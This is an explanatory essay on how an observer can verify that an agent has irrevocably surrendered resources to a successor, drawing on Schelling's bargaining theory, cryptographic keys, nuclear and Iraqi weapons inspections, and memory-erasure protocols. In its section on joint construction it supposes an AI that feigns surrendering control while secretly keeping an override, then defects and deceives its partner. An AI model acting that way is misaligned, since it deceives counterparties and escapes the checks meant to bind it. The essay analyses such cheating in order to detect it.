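# Verifying that an agent has irrevocably surrendered control of resources to a successor

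## Handing control to a successor, and what an observer must be shown

An agent irrevocably surrenders control of resources when it transfers them to a successor and keeps no way of getting them back. The resources might be money, a machine, an online account or the authority to sign contracts. People have long done this with irrevocable trusts, in which the person who contributes property gives up the right to reclaim it and the trustee has to follow the terms of the deed. In a more recent version, a computer program takes the trustee's place. The agent chooses a program, gives it the resources and gives up control. Other people can then work out what will happen to the resources by reading the program, without having to predict the agent's later decisions.

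The transferor is the agent that gives up control. The successor is the agent, program or institution that receives control and that people expect to act on a known policy. The observer is whoever the transferor hopes to convince, such as a business partner or a rival. Even a real surrender may achieve nothing if the observer cannot check it.

### Why anyone would give up control

The case for giving up control irrevocably comes from bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that in negotiations where more for one side means less for the other, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before writing it up at Yale.

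His main example is the sale of a house. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely announces that he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. To make the announcement true, the buyer places an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At exactly $16,000, he comes out $4,000 ahead. At any higher price p, he is left with 20,000 − p − 5,000, a loss of more than $1,000, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

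The bet works only if the seller learns of it and believes it is real. Otherwise, Schelling writes, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility".

The bet is also vulnerable because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000. The third party collects the $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the bet prevents, so he does better to accept the small sum. The buyer is then free to pay $19,000 again. Schelling concludes that most such contractual commitments only move the negotiation to a different person, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or to tempt. He suggests betting with so many people that it would be too expensive to gather them all, or using an institution that would lose its business if it renegotiated.

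Delegation is another way to bind oneself. The buyer can send an agent who is authorized to pay at most $16,000, when the board of directors that set the limit cannot meet again for several months. Or he can send a messenger so far away that new orders could not arrive before the deadline. Both tactics depend on the agent being unable to change the instructions, and the other side must be able to see this. Schelling also mentions agents with their own reasons to stand firm. A motor insurer, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can, because it has a reputation to protect in all its future cases.

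Some of his examples are mechanical, such as time locks on bank vaults and trucks that carried signs warning that the driver had no control over the alarm or the lock. A robber who believes the sign has no reason to threaten the driver. But the sign is cheap to paint, and an owner could put one on a truck with an ordinary lock. The robber has no quick way to tell whether the sign is true.

When commitments take time to verify, two parties can bind themselves to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain over a sale by letter, with each letter binding its writer from the moment of signing. Both may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, which makes a sale impossible. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the same problem for AI systems in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs each lock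 a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and by the time either can verify what the other has done, the successors' demands add up to 120%.

Each AI could try to avoid conflict by demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has already made an incompatible demand, but the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this always helps. An AI might leave out the exception because it expects a rival who knew of it to exploit it by demanding a lot. Surrendering control therefore doesn't automatically benefit anyone, and a method that takes weeks to convince the observer leaves plenty of time for both AIs to make incompatible demands.

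### Building the successor in front of witnesses

An observer who reads a program's listing can't tell from it whether the owner's machine is running that program or something else. This is a problem for using software as an agent for Schelling's purposes, though software otherwise looks ideal because a program consists only of its instructions. An engineer could attach a debugger to the processor, copy out the memory and try to reconstruct the running program. But this is slow and difficult, and an owner who expected the inspection might have rigged the machine to give false readings.

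Tim Freeman, a contributor to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, proposed a way around the problem. Suppose that a machine A wants to convince a machine B that it will act according to some source code S. B does not try to examine A. Instead:

1. A and B set up a manufacturing process that both of them can monitor.
2. They use it to build a new machine, A′, and both watch to make sure that A′ runs S.
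3. A gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

From then on B deals with A′, whose program B knows because it saw A′ being made. In the terms above, A is the transferor, A′ is the successor and B is the observer.

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, described a related arrangement on the same list, starting with how companies cooperate. Two companies can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which brings agency costs because managers and staff pursue their own ends at the owners' expense. Two AIs might avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is), and then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only while it was under construction, which Dai thought "much easier" than establishing what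 code an existing AI is running.

He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. They could all adopt a common goal if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, enforced and verified the change. But as groups combine, there are fewer third parties to choose from, and once only two groups are left there are none.

Dai later changed the last step of Freeman's procedure so that B also gives its resources to the new machine and shuts down. He called this secure joint construction. Both parties are now transferors, each is the other's observer, and they share one successor. They can enforce an agreement without a court because after the merger nobody is left who could break it. He conjectured that two AIs could reach exactly the same agreements by this method as through common knowledge of each other's source code. He acknowledged that the method doesn't settle which agreement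 the parties should reach and that it assumes the necessary technology exists.

When asked for a precise model, he offered a simple one. A construction service takes a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player may then transfer its resources to its machine, which makes that player's moves afterward. The game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets, say, 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if everybody has transferred and defects otherwise. If both transfer, each gets 3. A player that openly holds back faces a machine that defects against it, and can get no more than 1. Neither player therefore gains by holding back, and both transfer.

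Player A might instead appear to transfer control but secretly keep the ability to make its own move. The shared machine registers two transfers and cooperates. A then overrides its own move with a defection and gets 5, while B gets 0. Since 5 is more than the 3 A would get from mutual cooperation, A has a reason to keep this ability if it can. B can work this out too, so it has a reason to stay out of the merger. The argument for transferring is therefore sound only if secretly keeping control is impossible or B would notice it.

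A reader of Dai's proposal objected that somebody must be able to observe that the irrevocable transfer of authority has happened, which requires being able to trust every entity that owes some allegiance to A or B. A may have staff, partners or subordinate programs that never entered the factory, and any of them might hold something back on A's behalf.

The same reader worried about which side goes first, because a successor that has given up its predecessor's freedom is vulnerable until the other side has done the same, and the two may be far apart. The reader compared this to two people on the phone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

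Dai had a good answer to the worry about who transfers first. The parties can program the joint machine so that if B fails to transfer, it acts exactly as A would have, and if A fails to transfer, it acts exactly as B would have. Then neither loses anything by going first. Another participant suggested handing over resources visibly and a little at a time, so that a cheat could steal only the latest installment. The reader replied that some resources cannot be divided this way, such as privileges and obligations that involve outsiders.

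Both remedies address a party that visibly fails to transfer its resources, but not one that appears to transfer them while keeping some control. The proposal's whole appeal was that B could inspect A′ instead of A, a machine whose construction B never witnessed. Watching the construction of A′ does establish what A′ will do. But B must still verify that A gives everything up when it shuts down, and that depends on what A did before the factory opened. If A had copied its passwords to a safe place the week before, every later step would look the same to B.

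### Keys, signatures, hashes and ledgers

Controlling an asset that computers manage mostly means knowing a secret. A few standard tools determine what an observer can see when such an asset changes hands.

A private key is a very large secret number that software picks at random. In Bitcoin it lies between 1 and roughly 10⁷⁷, so nobody will find it by guessing. The software uses it to calculate a second number, the public key, which the owner can show to everybody. Bitcoin software takes a fixed, publicly known point G on a certain curve and "adds" it to itself x times, where x is the private key. The result, xG, is the public key. This calculation is quick, but no known method lets an ordinary computer reverse it and recover x in a useful amount of time, though a large enough quantum computer could.

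The holder of a private key can use software to combine it with a message and produce a digital signature, which is a short string of numbers. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can run a test that passes only if the signer knew the private key. The test does not reveal the private key, and it fails if even one character of the message has been changed.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed, but it doesn't show how many people have the key. The key is a number, so anyone with a copy can produce equally valid signatures, and there is no mathematical way to tell which holder made them.

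A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the file gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the transferor publishes the hash of the successor's program, the observer can calculate the hash of a copy of the program and compare the two. A match shows that the copy is the program the transferor named, but not that the successor's machine is running it.

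A public ledger is a list of transactions that many computers store and keep in agreement, so that no single owner can secretly edit it. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known examples. The computers group transactions into blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. Altering an old entry would change its block's hash, which would no longer match the hash recorded in the next block. An entry might record that 100 coins now belong to a certain public key. To transfer them, someone must submit an order with a signature that matches that key. Anyone can read the list and check the signatures.

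The transferor can hand over 100 coins in two ways. The first is to tell the successor its private key. This changes nothing on the ledger, so the observer sees nothing, and both the transferor and the successor can then spend the coins. The second is for the successor's machine to generate a new private key and publish only the matching public key, and for the transferor to sign an order that moves the coins to that public key. The observer can check this transfer on the ledger. Once the coins have moved, an old copy of the transferor's key can't be used to spend them.

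The second method is plainly better, but it doesn't show that only the successor knows the new key. If the transferor set up the computer on which the successor generated the key, the transferor may know it too.

### Four claims in one

When a transferor announces that it has surrendered its resources for good, it is making several claims at once.

- Transfer: the successor can now direct the resources.
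- Exclusivity: nobody except the successor can.
- Irrevocability: nothing the transferor does later, alone or with helpers, can restore its control.
- Independence: the successor does not obey the transferor. It follows the policy that the observer knows about, whatever the transferor may later say to it.

Transfer is by far the easiest to demonstrate. The observer picks an unpredictable number and asks the successor to sign it. A valid signature shows that the successor can use the key, or at least that it can get a signature from someone who has it. The successor would also pass if it secretly forwarded each request to the transferor. For most practical purposes, one successful trial is enough.

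The other three claims are negative: nobody else holds control, the transfer cannot be reversed, and the successor would not follow the original agent's orders. An observer learns nothing about any of them from seeing correct signatures, however many there are. Some of the claims can also be true while others are false, as some ordinary situations show.

A transferor can hand over an email account by letting the successor choose a new password. Transfer is complete once the successor logs in with it, but the transferor may still have access. When a person logs in to a website, the site typically gives the browser a token, a random string that the browser sends with each later request so that the person need not retype the password. Some services cancel all existing tokens when the password changes, and others do not. If this one does not, the transferor can still read and send mail from a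 laptop that was already logged in. Exclusivity has then failed, even though the transferor does not know the new password. Irrevocability may well have failed too, because the transferor might be able to use the open session to change the recovery address, request a password reset and lock the successor out.

Suppose the transferor writes down a private key before handing it over. Keeping a copy is the most obvious way for the successor's control to fail to be exclusive. The successor can protect any coins by moving them to a new key at once, but if both parties try to move them, the first to get a transaction onto the ledger succeeds. Other uses of the key are harder to protect. Anyone with the copy can still sign statements with the old key. If outsiders identify the successor only by that key, as the holder of a licence or a party to a contract, the successor may be unable to change it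 without their consent.

Other people can also have some control over the resources when the transferor has none. A manufacturer might keep a master key to the device in which the successor stores its secrets. If the transferor has no influence over the manufacturer, it cannot get the resources back, so its surrender is irrevocable. But the successor's control is not exclusive, and an observer who relied on the successor's promise could lose out because of the manufacturer, which took no part in the deal.

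A harder case is a transferor that holds no copy of any key and cannot spend the coins, but can switch off the successor's machine. Under a strict reading of the definitions it may pass on every count, since switching off the machine does not give it back the coins. It still has a veto, which matters or not depending on what the successor has promised. If the successor has promised to refuse any price above $16,000, switching it off does not help the seller in Schelling's story, because a stopped machine cannot pay more either. If it has promised to pay a supplier on delivery, the transferor can wait until the goods arrive and then switch it off, which is as bad for the supplier as taking the money back. The veto also gives the transferor leverage over the successor, which can carry out its policy only while running and so has a reason to listen to whoever controls its power supply. An observer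 should therefore ask who can stop the successor as well as who can spend, and count a power to stop it as an override, meaning a way to undo or steer the handover that does not rely on a retained copy of a key.

Finally, a transferor may give up all direct control and still be able to recover the resources by asking for them. Suppose the successor generated its own key, nobody else has ever seen it, every old session is closed and the transferor has no access to the machine. If the successor is a loyal program that would return everything on request, the surrender is not literally irrevocable, because the transferor can still ask. The successor's independence is still worth treating as a separate claim, because examining keys, accounts or hardware would not reveal this problem. The observer has to know how the successor would respond to a message that nobody has sent yet.

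The successor might also keep every coin but still not be independent, because it accepts new instructions about how to spend them. Schelling's messenger avoided this by being too far away for orders to reach him in time, but a program on a network is rarely out of reach.

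## Why absence of a copy is harder to prove than a transfer

The successor shows that it has the key by signing the observer's number. A transferor that had kept a copy and was willing to admit it could prove that in the same way. But if the observer asks the transferor to sign and it answers that it can't, it may have no copy or may be declining to use one.

An observer can confirm a transfer by checking one event on the successor's machine, but proving that no copy remains would require checking every place one could be, including the transferor's old disks, a rented server abroad and a partner's safe. A Bitcoin private key is at most 78 digits long, short enough to write on the back of a receipt. Even if the observer searched many places and found nothing, there could still be a copy somewhere else.

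### A cheat who follows every step

A cleverer test might seem to be the answer. But no test can work if four things are true:

1. Anyone who can read ordinary information can copy it without changing the original.
2. The observer sees only the messages it receives and the things it inspects.
3. The transferor may have storage that the observer doesn't know about.
4. A copy that nobody uses has no visible effect.

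An honest transferor follows the observer's procedure and erases its key at the end. A dishonest one does the same, but the night before, it copies the key to a memory stick and puts the stick in a drawer. Copying doesn't change the original key, so the machine looks the same to the observer in both cases. The observer doesn't know to look in the drawer, and the stick does nothing until somebody plugs it in.

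The observer therefore gets the same evidence from an honest transferor as from one that keeps a hidden copy, and any rule applied to that evidence gives the same verdict on both. Random questions and spot checks don't change this. A test that passes the honest transferor 99% of the time also passes the cheat 99% of the time, and a stricter test fails both more often. An observer who started out thinking there was a 20% chance of a hidden copy should still think so afterward, because the evidence was equally likely either way.

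An observer can't tell an honest transferor from a careful cheat, so an honest transferor may give up its resources and still not be believed. This argument applies only to cheats who make no mistakes, since a test can catch a transferor that leaves a backup in an account the observer knows about. It also doesn't suggest that cheating is common.

Cryptographers face the same problem in certified deletion, which means proving that one has destroyed data. Kundu and Tan (2022), in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion*, describe Alice, who sends Bob an encrypted message and then changes her mind. She can't stop the decryption key from reaching him eventually, so she asks him to prove that he has deleted the encrypted text. If that text is ordinary data, any certificate from Bob can convince her only that he has deleted one copy of it.

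*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019), which introduced certified deletion, compares the encrypted text to a locked safe. If Bob gives back a real safe, he no longer has it, but he could give back an encrypted file and keep a copy that he can read once he gets the key. *Proving Erasure* (2019) applies the point to a server that has to erase a user's data but cannot prove that it kept no secret backup. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) still begins from the impossibility of proving that ordinary information has been deleted.

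A transferor usually has a harder time than Bob proving that no copy exists. Bob holds a message that he can't read yet, whereas the transferor may have known its key for years and had many chances to write it down.

### Where the assumptions can fail

A method that proves absence has to make at least one of the four assumptions false.

Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state generally can't be copied, and measuring one disturbs it. If Alice sends Bob a message encoded in a quantum state, the measurement that produces his certificate of deletion can also ruin his chance of reading the message. This doesn't force Bob to delete anything, as Kundu and Tan point out, but he can't both convince Alice that he has deleted the message and read it later. This doesn't help when the transferor already knows the key as an ordinary number.

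Besides seeing messages and the results of inspections, the observer can watch a key being created. If the new machine A′ in Tim Freeman's procedure generates its key while B is watching, B knows the key's whole history. Trusted hardware can take the observer's place by reporting which program is running, which shows whether that program could ever have released the key. Either way, the watching has to start before the key exists, because one unobserved minute is enough time to make a copy. These methods therefore work for new keys but not for the passwords that A brought with it.

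Hidden storage is less worrying if the observer knows exactly how much memory a device has. The observer can order the device to fill all of that memory with other data, which leaves no room for the key. But a typical private key is only 32 bytes, and the device might send it elsewhere before the test begins. The observer therefore has to account for both the device and everything it could have communicated with.

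An observer cannot detect an unused copy of a key. A copy of the old key cannot spend coins that have already moved to a new one, but if the coins have not moved, the observer can wait to see whether anybody uses a copy.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance the transferor kept a copy. It also thinks anyone with a copy has a 10% chance each year of using it in a way the observer would notice. A year passes and the observer notices no such use.

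Out of 1,000 transferors like this one, 200 would have kept a copy, and 20 of those would have used it by now. That leaves 180 cheats who have stayed quiet and 800 honest transferors, so the chance that a quiet transferor has a copy is 180/980, or about 18.4%. After n quiet years, the probability is

0.2 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8).

| Quiet years | Probability of a retained copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
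| 1 | 18.4% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2.9% |

Getting below 5% takes 15 years with no sign of a copy. Few people can wait that long to settle a bargain. The seller in Schelling's story, for example, has to decide whether to accept $16,000 while the buyer is still interested.

Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that a cheat is equally likely to act in any year. A stolen key is often worth most at one moment, such as the day before the successor makes a large payment. A sensible cheat would wait until then, because using the key earlier would expose the cheat and might lead the successor to change the key.

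Suppose that half the cheats are patient in this way and the other half still act at 10% a year. After five quiet years, 59 of the 100 impatient cheats remain, along with all 100 patient ones. The probability of a retained copy is then 159/959, or 16.6%. Until the decisive moment arrives, it never falls below 100/900, or 11.1%, however long the observer waits. With each quiet year, a larger share of the remaining cheats are those saving the copy for when it will do the most damage.

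### Correct declarations and complete ones

Arms inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks governments' declarations of their nuclear material. A declaration is correct if all the listed material is accounted for and none of it has gone into weapons, and complete if the government has no other material. Inspectors can check correctness by examining the material on the list. Completeness, like the absence of a copy, is harder to check because they must rule out anything that isn't on the list.

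IAEA inspectors long concentrated on declared facilities. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work in 1991 made the flaw in this obvious, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Over the next two years, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed that the agency had to verify completeness as well as correctness. The IAEA then started Programme 93 + 2, a multi-year effort to get better at detecting clandestine activity.

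Completeness is still much harder to establish. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it reached this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the next year's report again gave 75 countries the broader conclusion, with 63 still under evaluation.

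An observer can also lose knowledge. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025. They had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the declared material there, which included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, so even the correctness of Iran's declaration was in doubt. Copying a key takes much less effort than moving 440 kg of uranium, so an observer who stops watching a key loses track of it much sooner.

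### Weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, then destroy them or give them up under international supervision. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was to check that Iraq complied. The Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in 1999.

UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that Iraq declared 48 missiles and destroyed them while inspectors watched. In 1992 Iraq admitted that it had had another 85 and said it had already destroyed them in secret. In 1995 it said it had also secretly destroyed 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads that it had filled with biological agents.

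Iraq told the Security Council in a 1997 letter that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded" because it had not expected to have to prove it to anybody. The letter appears in an account of UNSCOM's difficulties published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Inspectors had to determine whether Iraq had blown up all the weapons and buried them in the desert, or had blown up some and kept the rest. They would find wreckage in either case, so finding it could not prove that Iraq had kept none.

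Iraq made verification harder by moving and planting wreckage and by giving false accounts. It produced a document to show that it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but UNSCOM checked aerial photographs from that day and saw no warheads and no sign of destruction. Iraq also took inspectors to the spot where it said it had destroyed missile launchers that same month. Photographs again showed no sign of this, and Iraq changed the date to October. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq had coached its witnesses to support the false account until August 1997.

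The inspectors could reconstruct more when they had a reliable total to start from. They had one for the Scud missiles, because Iraq had imported 819 operational ones and the supplier had the serial numbers. Inspectors dug up the remains, compared the serial numbers and accounted for 817 missiles by 1997. For the biological bombs, they had only Iraq's figure of 157, and they had verified 128 of those when they left the country in March 2003.

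Inspectors had the least evidence about the seed stocks, the small samples of microbes from which Iraq grew its biological agents. One vial can produce a large quantity of agent, and anyone who has opened it can start new vials from it. UNMOVIC judged that accounting for all the stock from opened vials would be "virtually impossible". A private key is more like the vial than the missile, because anyone who holds it can copy it. No supplier can say how many copies there should be, so an observer can't work out how many remain by subtracting the number destroyed.

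Some of the totals were unreliable too. The report on Iraq's disarmament sent to the Security Council with UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) warns that many of its balances started from Iraq's own figures. In July 1998 an inspector found an air force document listing the chemical bombs that Iraq used in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it from her. Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, later told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that Iraq had declared the use of 19,500 bombs, against 13,000 in the document. That left 6,500 bombs, and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, unaccounted for.

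UNSCOM had to withdraw some favorable conclusions. For its first four years, it often took Iraq's declarations at face value and reported progress to the Council on that basis. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected. Soon afterward, the inspectors received a large collection of documents showing that Iraq had seriously misled them.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show it still had banned weapons or certify it had none. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and a mistake would be very likely under such a rule. But Iraq may not have been able to meet the opposite rule, which required it to prove that it had nothing. In January 2003, Blix said his inspectors presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it didn't. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but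 he had seen no convincing evidence of this.

The United States and its allies invaded two months later. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". Iraq's central claim had been largely true for about twelve years, but Iraq could not prove it. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving the negative "a mission impossible" in many cases for a country under inspection.

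Iraq is an imperfect example of the honest transferor, though. It had lied repeatedly and kept some production equipment, so inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that new revelations made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted, but that continued denial also kept them in place.

South Africa and Libya admitted to past weapons programs and invited inspectors in, and UNMOVIC notes that their declarations were accepted. They presumably couldn't have proved the absence of every item any more than Iraq could, but their behavior gave inspectors less reason to suspect a hidden stock. In the calculation above, this means starting well below 20%.

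### How inspection and records make absence probable

Arguably, nobody needed proof in Iraq's case. The Conversation's *Iraq weapons inspections* (2021) argues that the inspectors showed that disarmament can be verified "to a high degree of confidence", and that the search after the war supported their findings. According to a text published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA had no important questions left about Iraq's nuclear disarmament by December 1998, though it was still unsure that its knowledge was complete.

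The inspectors made this progress by comparing many kinds of evidence. They examined import records, interviewed scientists, questioned defectors and foreign suppliers, and tested equipment for chemical residues. To hide its program, Iraq would have needed to make all of this evidence agree. In 1995, for instance, inspectors were investigating how much growth medium, the nutrient for cultivating bacteria, Iraq had imported. Under this pressure, Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents in bulk. UNMOVIC concluded that even a heavily guarded program can't be entirely hidden from an effective inspection system.

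An inspection this good can provide much stronger evidence than waiting. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 transferors have kept a copy, and that an inspection would find nine in ten of the copies. It catches 180 cheats and misses 20, so a transferor that passes has a 20/820, or 2.4%, chance of having a copy. It would take about 22 years of silence to lower the chance that far. The weak point is the nine-in-ten detection rate, which has to hold for people who know that an inspection is coming, and is zero for a cheat who keeps the copy on a memory stick in a drawer that nobody opens.

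The inspectors in Iraq also had a lot of evidence to look for. Weapons programs need factories and tonnes of imported material, and UNSCOM knew the names of more than 3,500 people who had been involved in Iraq's. Even so, the Commonwealth Institute thought the inspectors' methods might never have resolved some of the remaining doubts. By contrast, someone working alone can copy a key in a moment and leave nothing for inspectors to test for residues. A large company might be easier to inspect than a single person or program, because some copies would show up in its automatic backups, access logs or interviews with its employees.

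For keys, records made at the time are more useful than evidence gathered later. Inspectors were present when Iraq destroyed its 48 declared missiles and some 22,000 filled chemical munitions, so they didn't have to excavate the remains years later to find out what had happened. By 2003, Blix was asking Iraq for old budgets, letters of credit and the names of engineers, hoping to reconstruct other events that a few witnesses with a camera could have recorded in 1991.

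A transferor that expects to have to prove it kept no copy of a key can invite the observer in early, give the access logs to someone who has no reason to alter them, and destroy its old disks in front of witnesses. But a film of someone crushing a disk shows only that this disk is gone, and there may be copies elsewhere. The record is much more convincing if it begins before the key exists and covers every machine that has ever held it. In Iraq, for example, biological inspections began only in August 1991, four months after the Security Council's order, and by then Iraq had had time to clean up many of the sites.

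## Proving that a key has been erased

When a transferor announces that it has erased a key from a distant machine, the observer needs a way to check. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) addresses a similar problem. An engineer who looks after hundreds of small sensors can't easily visit each one to remove malware, and an infected sensor may falsely report that it has wiped itself. The engineer therefore sends the sensor enough new data to fill its memory, which leaves no room for anything old, and then makes it show that it has stored all the new data.

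### Filling the memory

Suppose the device has n bits of writable memory. With the observer in the engineer's place, the basic procedure is as follows:

1. The observer generates n random bits and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes each bit into its memory, over whatever was there before.
3. Once all the bits have arrived, the device sends them back.
4. The observer compares them with the originals.

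The device needs two small routines for this, one to receive and write data and one to read and send it. They are stored in read-only memory, where malware can't alter them.

A device that secretly keeps s bits of its old contents has only n − s bits left for the random data. A memory of that size has 2ⁿ⁻ˢ possible states, and each state leads to one answer. The device can therefore answer correctly for at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ of the 2ⁿ strings the observer might have sent, so it passes with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. That is about one in a thousand if it keeps 10 bits, and about one in 10⁷⁷ if it keeps a 256-bit key. If it keeps 100 bits of the key so that the rest can be worked out later, it still passes at most about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Compression doesn't improve these odds, because random data doesn't compress, and a faster processor doesn't improve them either.

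Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik had the device reply with a message authentication code, a short checksum that depends on a key. They used the last bits of the random data as the key, so the device can't start the calculation until it has received everything. With a plain hash, the device could do the calculation as the bits arrived and never store them. On a MicaZ sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the fastest checksum took another 28.

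They also considered a check that takes less work because it covers only a random sample of the memory. It is much better at detecting malware than keys. By their formula, checking 512 of 5,120 blocks has a better than 99% chance of detecting a program that occupies 51 blocks, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a key that fits in one.

Even the full test might miss a key, because a key is small enough to fit in memory that the test doesn't overwrite. The device needs working memory to run the procedure, about 200 bytes in the basic version, and can't fill it with random data. Perito and Tsudik suggest including this memory in the checksum, since the observer can calculate what it should contain. They leave out regions with special functions, which on the sensor's processor include the first 96 bytes of internal memory. Those bytes could hold three keys if someone found a way to store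 them there without disrupting the device.

### When the owner is the suspect

The proof depends on the observer knowing exactly how much memory the device has, and on the device getting no outside help during the test. Perito and Tsudik also assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and they note that no software test can work against someone who alters it. This assumption is reasonable when the suspect is malware, which can't add a memory chip to the board, but a transferor who owns the machine can.

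The procedure also isn't designed to stop a laboratory from recovering overwritten data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) distinguishes this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic examination of the device. Malware can't carry out such an examination, but a transferor that keeps the device might pay someone to do it.

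A more basic problem is that a transferor who chooses when the test begins can copy the key elsewhere first, pass the test honestly and then restore the key. A proof of erasure is therefore almost worthless as evidence of surrender if the transferor has held the key for any length of time.

A proof of erasure is more useful on the successor's machine. In Tim Freeman's procedure, A and B watch the construction of a new machine A′, but they may have to build it from a computer that A used to own. The proof can show B that none of A's old software remains in the writable memory. Perito and Tsudik also describe a way to install the new program in the same step. The observer encrypts the program and sends it in place of random data. Without the decryption key, the device can't tell the difference. Once the device has proved that it stored everything, the observer reveals the key and the device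 decrypts the program. If the successor then generates its own private key on this machine, no program left over from A will be there to record it.

### Timing the answers to exclude a helper

A device with a radio could pass the test without erasing its old key by sending the random data to a nearby computer, which would store it and send back the right answers. Perito and Tsudik proposed jamming the radio during the test, but jamming is illegal on some frequencies and an attacker can sometimes get around it. Others have suggested using a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

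*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) replaces the assumption of isolation with a minimum distance between the helper and the observer. It proves that no protocol can work if the helper may be right beside the observer, but that one exists for any minimum distance greater than zero. An observer who demands an answer within a microsecond rules out any helper more than 150 metres away, because even light couldn't make the round trip in time.

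Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, turned this into protocols with a definite bound on the chance of cheating. In the simplest one, the observer again fills the memory with random data, now divided into m blocks. It then picks a block at random, asks for its contents and times the reply, and repeats this for r rounds. A distant helper may hold all the data and may even rewrite the device's memory between rounds, but it can't answer a question in time. A device that keeps s bits of old data passes with probability at most

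(1 − 1/m)ʳ + 2⁻ˢ.

The second term is the chance from the basic procedure. The first term arises because the observer now samples the blocks. If m is 256 and the device has overwritten one block with a key, the device passes each round with probability 255/256.

Bursuc and colleagues also designed two protocols that send less data. The observer sends a short seed, and the device uses it to calculate a long chain of linked hashes that fills its memory. If the device discards some of the hashes, it has to recalculate them when the observer asks for them, and the observer can detect the delay.

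Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers. A laptop about a metre away acted as the observer, connected by Bluetooth. The researchers tried six hash functions and erased 2 KB on the two slower devices and up to 8 KB on the fastest. The table gives total times in seconds for four of the protocols, each with its fastest hash function. One of the four is a 2011 design by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, which also fills the memory from a short seed but needs isolation.

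| Protocol | Needs isolation | Memory erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Yes | All | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Yes | All | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | No | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter seed version | No | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best everywhere. The two that send random data were slow on the CC2652, even though it has the fastest processor, because its newer version of Bluetooth added more overhead to each message. The 2011 design has the worst running time in theory, since its work grows with the square of the memory size, but it did well on the small amounts of memory tested.

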